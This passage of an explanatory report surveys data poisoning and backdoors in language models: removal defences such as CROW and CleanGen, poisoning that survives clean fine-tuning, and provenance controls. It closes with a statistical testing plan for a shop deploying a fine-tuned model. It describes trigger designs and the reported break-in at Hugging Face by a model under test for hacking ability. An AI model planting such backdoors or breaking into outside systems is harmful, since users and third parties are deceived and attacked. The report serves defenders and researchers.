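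CROW left the model closest to guessing on the two attacks it weakened most. Some of the apparent removal may therefore be general damage, since a model that writes worse answers might also write less pointed ones. Das and colleagues used the settings published by CROW's designers, and gentler settings might do less harm. The researchers did not test pruning because they consider activations to reflect any change in the weights. Their reasoning supports expecting CROW to detect the same backdoors as pruning, but the two methods may not repair the model equally well.

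The experiments are much less informative about praise, because the judge's scale runs from "no negativity" to extreme hostility, and a neutral answer and a glowing one both score close to 0. This scale may mostly explain why Das and colleagues conclude that positive biases are hard to plant. They base that conclusion on the fact that no attack lowered the average score for any topic below 1.0. Yan and colleagues, who counted positive answers directly, did plant a clear bias in favour of OpenAI. The experiments also did not test whether CROW or CleanGen can remove a planted advertisement.

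### How much of CleanGen's success comes from the reference model?

CleanGen brought the negativity scores close to the original model's for every topic and poison rate, the best removal result on real bias in any of these tests. But its reference model was the original Llama-2-7B-chat, the model the attacker had started from, so any answer generated mostly by the reference model would be free of the planted bias.

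The MMLU scores suggest that the reference model can supply much of the output. In one model trained to prefer negative answers about Biden, the attack had reduced the MMLU score to 19%. With CleanGen it scored 47%, about the same as the reference model. Such a large recovery cannot be explained by CleanGen leaving the suspect model's tokens alone, which is how Das and colleagues interpret scores slightly above the original. They do not report how many tokens CleanGen replaced in the answers about Biden, OpenAI and abortion.

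People fine-tune models to make them behave differently from the base model. If a company teaches a model its own product names or report format, those tokens will also be far more probable than in the reference model, and CleanGen may remove them. MMLU cannot measure this loss, because the fine-tuning in these experiments was not meant to add knowledge. A better test would fine-tune a model on a useful skill and a bias together, then measure how much of each remains.

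CleanGen also requires two models in memory, which Das and colleagues count as doubling the computation, and it can miss a bias that the reference model shares.

Other defences examine the prompt when the model is used. ONION deletes words that make a prompt less predictable to GPT-2. In Kim and Lee's tests on Llama-2-7B, it reduced the rate of insults triggered by the rare token from 83.5% to 29.4%, but the rate triggered by sentence structure fell only from 96.3% to 86.6%. When a topic or task activates the bias, ONION has no unusual word to delete.

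### Steering a model away from its backdoor

Defenders can try to switch off a behaviour with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it generates text. This needs no retraining, but the defender has to find the right vector. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. One vector, built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect models with hidden behaviours, worked no better than random vectors.

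A steering direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knows the trigger has already found the most important part of the backdoor. No single adjustment turned off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. The same could be true of other repairs, so CleanGen's good MMLU scores do not rule out damage to written answers.

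Even when a repair stops the behaviour, the bias may still be in the weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Their work does not concern bias, but CROW or MB-Defense may likewise hide a bias without removing it. One could check this by fine-tuning the repaired model on harmless data and testing whether the bias returns.

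### Poison that was there before the fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning is also a poor safeguard against a poisoned base model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison. This trained the models to run an attacker's command in certain situations, such as when a request contained a file path with a particular company's name. The researchers then put the models through clean instruction fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

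Each model had 32 tries at each test request, and the attack counted as successful if the command appeared at least once. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For a rare string of symbols, the rates at the same three stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The benchmark scores of the poisoned and unpoisoned models differed by less than a point after pre-training.

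Counting the best of 32 tries makes the attack look stronger than a single answer would. If $p$ is the average chance of success on one try, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{32} \ge 0.927, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \ge 0.079$$

A success rate of 92.7% could therefore mean a chance of only about 8% per try, although the true average may be higher. For a bias, the rate per answer matters more, because each user sees one answer at a time. The result is still good evidence of persistence, since the later training barely changed the success rate.

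According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), *Malice in Agentland* (2025) also found that clean reinforcement learning could improve a backdoored model's performance on ordinary tasks while leaving the attack's success rate essentially unchanged. Both cases concern harmful actions by AI agents. A bias in ordinary answers might fade faster, because clean training data is more likely to include the topics that activate it.

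The backdoor hardly showed in the base models that Hu and colleagues tested until clean fine-tuning taught them the chat format. A defender who compared the fine-tuned model with its base would therefore see a new harmful behaviour and might blame the fine-tuning data, even though it was clean. A poisoned base model would also undermine several of the methods above. Every copy in a vote would inherit the bias, and weight mixing and CleanGen would fail if the defender used that base as the trusted model.

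## What can someone who fine-tunes or downloads an open-weight model do?

A fine-tuner can record who supplied each example, train a clean control model, and compare it with the new model on the questions users will ask. These steps should reveal many strong biases and help trace them to a source. Someone who downloads a finished model without its data or base model can do much less. They can use hashes and signatures to check that the file is the one its publisher released, but that version may already be biased.

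### Known attacks on public models

Hubs such as Hugging Face let anyone upload datasets, adapters and whole models. Li and colleagues list four ways to attack a fine-tuned model: shared adapters, poisoned data, direct changes to the weights, and fine-tuning services that accept customers' data.

Most evidence of real attacks concerns malicious code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. That count is no longer recent, and it doesn't show how many models are biased, because a bias can be planted without putting a harmful program in the model's files. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also relied on code. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says model test was behind Hugging Face hack*, the attacker was a model that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and it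 used a poisoned dataset to run code in Hugging Face's data pipeline.

Microsoft's November 2026 account of post-training attacks is about coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that Paxton-Fear first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then used just ten training examples to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and on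 unfamiliar subjects.

Antipov's experiment and PoisonForge both use ten poisoned examples, but they are not equivalent. Antipov gives no success rate and mentions no clean examples alongside the ten. Antipov's experiment is therefore better evidence that altering and republishing a model takes few resources than that ten bad examples can corrupt a large dataset. It also planted a security flaw rather than a bias.

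There seems to be no documented case of someone deliberately planting a bias in a widely used open-weight model. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, found no public evidence of deliberate poisoning of any kind in such models. This is only mildly reassuring, because a planted bias is easy to mistake for an ordinary one. People can also disagree about what counts as poisoning. Semgrep notes that developers already train models to refuse some cybersecurity requests, which they call alignment but some users might call poisoning.

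### Records, hashes and signatures

Provenance is the record of where data and weights came from and what people have done to them since. Much of it relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. With a modern hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same code. To sign a file, the publisher combines its hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

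| Control | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded source for each example | Which contributor, website or model supposedly produced it | That the record is true, or that ten account names belong to ten people |
| A fixed dataset version with a hash | That today's file is identical to the one the team checked | That the checked file was clean |
| A cap on each contributor's share | That no account supplied more than a set number of examples | That the permitted number is harmless, or that one person did not use several accounts |
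| Signed weights | That the holder of a certain key approved exactly these weights | That the key's holder is honest, or trained on clean data |

*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends signing checkpoints and checking them at every stage of development, so that nobody can swap in a poisoned model unnoticed. The check has to cover the files received. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in four major coding agents. The agents requested a plugin version by its hash but never verified that the code they received matched that hash.

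Sources disagree about how much hashes help. Semgrep argues that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering in a model's weights, and calls for provenance standards and independent auditors. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it cannot affect anyone who keeps using the original release. A closed service, by contrast, can change its model without telling users.

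Comparing hashes does catch swapped files. But someone who wants a fine-tuned version has no trusted hash to compare it with, since its weights are supposed to differ from the original's. And if the original developer trained on poisoned data, the official hash matches a biased model. Semgrep compares this to a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable form) that secretly added a backdoor to whatever it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code would not have revealed the backdoor. A language model can similarly inherit a bias from a teacher model.

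A cap on what each contributor can supply needs to limit the number of examples as well as the percentage. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, a cap of 0.1% lets each account supply 50. Yan and colleagues needed only 26 to make a quarter of a model's answers about Joe Biden negative. A cap of nine examples would rule out a PoisonForge attack from a single account, but the dataset would then need at least 5,556 contributors.

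Limiting each account's share of the examples within each task is probably more useful. If no account can supply more than a tenth of the poems, for example, most poems will come from other people. Their ordinary poems should weaken a planted bias, if clean examples work by contradicting the poison. Developers who train on user feedback need similar limits, because *AI Integrity* warns that attackers could reward biased answers with positive ratings.

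### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, in March 2025. It covers both data and model poisoning, and recommends that dataset publishers post hashes that downloaders can verify. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, issued *AI Data Security*. Their advice includes tracking where data came from, checking hashes and signing trusted revisions.

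OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, ranks supply-chain risks third and data and model poisoning fourth in its 2025 list for language-model applications. It warns that a model card, the description published with a model, does not guarantee where the model came from.

This advice is sound, but it mostly covers where files come from and whether they have been altered. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) similarly argues that hashes, signatures and lineage records in general improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely. A team that follows the guidance will know which files it has, but still needs to test the model for bias.

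### A model for customer advice

Suppose that a kitchen shop fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 public examples so that it can advise customers. The team could work in this order:

1. Download the base model from its developer's own account, fix the version, and check the hash and any signature. Do the same for the dataset, and do not run programs that come with either.
2. Sort the examples by source and task, and look for contributors who supply most of the answers on one subject.
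3. Apply text filters and written rules for each task, then have someone read the examples for each task together.
4. Fine-tune the model, and train a clean control in the same way.
5. Put the same customer questions to the base model, the control and the new model, and compare the answers topic by topic.
6. If a bias appears, trace it to a source, remove that source's examples, retrain and test again.

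The data checks come first because changing the data later means retraining the model. The team also needs the later steps because filters miss most poisoned examples that read fluently. Li and colleagues also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

Sorting the examples by source and task can reveal patterns that reading a random sample would probably miss. Suppose that 40 of the examples concern stand mixers and one account supplied 30 of them. That account supplied 0.06% of the whole dataset but 75% of the mixer answers. Someone reading 500 random examples would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the 30. Once the 30 are in one list, a person can read them all in half an hour and notice if they keep recommending the same brand.

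Training a clean control is hard because the team doesn't know which examples are clean. One substitute is to keep all 50,000 instructions and have the base model write new responses. Both models then train on the same subjects, much as in the stricter control that Yan and colleagues used for Joe Biden. However, this control will share any bias already in the base model.

Another substitute is to retrain the model with one source left out at a time. Eight sources require eight extra training runs, which LoRA keeps practical for a model of this size. If the bias disappears only when the fifth source is missing, that source is the likely cause. The method can fail if two sources carry the same poison, since either one may be enough to plant the bias.

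To see what the control adds, suppose each model answers 400 questions about mixers. The base model recommends a certain brand in 4% of its answers and the new model in 19%. Poisoned data could explain the increase, but so could fine-tuning on kitchen advice, which might make any model name more brands. If the control recommends the brand in 17% of its answers, the new model is only 2 points higher, with a standard error of 2.7, and there is little reason to suspect the public responses. If the control's figure is 5%, the gap is 14 points, or about six standard errors, and something in the public responses is very likely responsible. Someone still has to read those responses, because honest reviewers may like the brand.

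A control also helps interpret changes in refusals and other safety behaviour. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples alone could weaken a model's safety training, so a difference from the base model is not evidence of an attack.

To look for biases that nobody suspects, the team could run Localize-and-Detect with its own customer topics as the list of tasks. If the team finds a bias but cannot trace its source, it can fall back on the removal methods in the previous section and at least test whether they worked.

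### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose that a planted behaviour appears in a share $q$ of a model's answers. The chance that one answer does not show it is $1-q$, so the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

For a 95% chance, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Rate of the behaviour, $q$ | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
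|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If none of 299 answers shows the behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%, but only for prompts like those in the test.

That condition matters because $q$ is the rate when the activation condition is met. If only a share $\pi$ of the test prompts meet it, and the behaviour never appears otherwise, the chance becomes

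$$1-(1-\pi q)^n$$

If a bias appears in 40% of a model's answers about mixers, six questions about mixers would probably reveal it. If only one test prompt in 200 concerns mixers, the tester needs 1,497 prompts for about the same chance of finding it, and a test with no prompts about mixers won't find it however long it is. In an extreme example from coding, Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes altered models that behaved normally on every task tested outside one topic and misbehaved every time on that topic.

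Spillover makes poisoning a little easier to detect. At the average spillover rate in PoisonForge, 0.47%, a tester would need 636 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the planted word at least once, and a single stray "Guatemala" would give them little reason to suspect an attack.

The shop's team should therefore divide its prompts by topic. With 60 topics and 30 prompts for each, every model answers 1,800 questions, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a 10% bias on any given topic. Bias can also depend on the user or on the conversation as a whole, so the team should ask some questions in different dialects and on behalf of different groups, and include some longer conversations. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a backdoor that could stay inactive until a session looks like an administrator's work, which short, isolated questions would not imitate.

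The rule is also too optimistic for behaviour that clean models also show. A single recommendation of a popular mixer is not evidence of poisoning, so the team has to compare rates between models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 19% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 80 prompts per model. For a rise from 5% to 6%, it needs more than 8,000. Small shifts towards something models already favour will therefore be hard to detect, even for a tester who knows what to ask about.

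### With neither the data nor the base model

A downloader in this position should first check whether the base model is really unavailable. Model cards often name it, and the configuration and vocabulary files narrow down the candidates. If a public model's weights are nearly identical to the suspect model's, it is probably the base or a close relative, and the downloader can compare the two.

Otherwise, the downloader can ask the model the topic-by-topic questions and compare its answers with those of several unrelated models. If one brand appears in 30% of the suspect model's answers but in less than 5% of the answers from each of five other models, the difference is worth investigating, although model families also differ for harmless reasons. Past customer questions make especially good prompts because a large enough set will include some that trigger any bias customers are likely to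 meet, even if the team would not have thought to ask them.

The downloader needs to run these tests on the exact version customers will use. Attackers can build models whose harmful behaviour appears only after someone fine-tunes them or quantises them (stores the weights with less precision to save memory), so a model that passes before these changes may fail afterwards.

Tools that inspect the weights, such as Microsoft's scanner, are worth running, but they mostly scan for other attacks. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can identify such edits. Fine-tuning usually changes far more of the network, so this result is weak evidence that the same inspection would find a bias planted through training data.

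A downloader who still wants to use the model can limit the damage a hidden bias could do. A shop, for example, could have ordinary software choose products by price, size and stock, and use the model only to explain the choice. It could also log the answers and count how often each brand appears, though customers will already have seen any bias this reveals. Such limits are harder to apply when the model judges people, as in résumé screening. A model whose base model and training data can be inspected would be safer for that kind of work.
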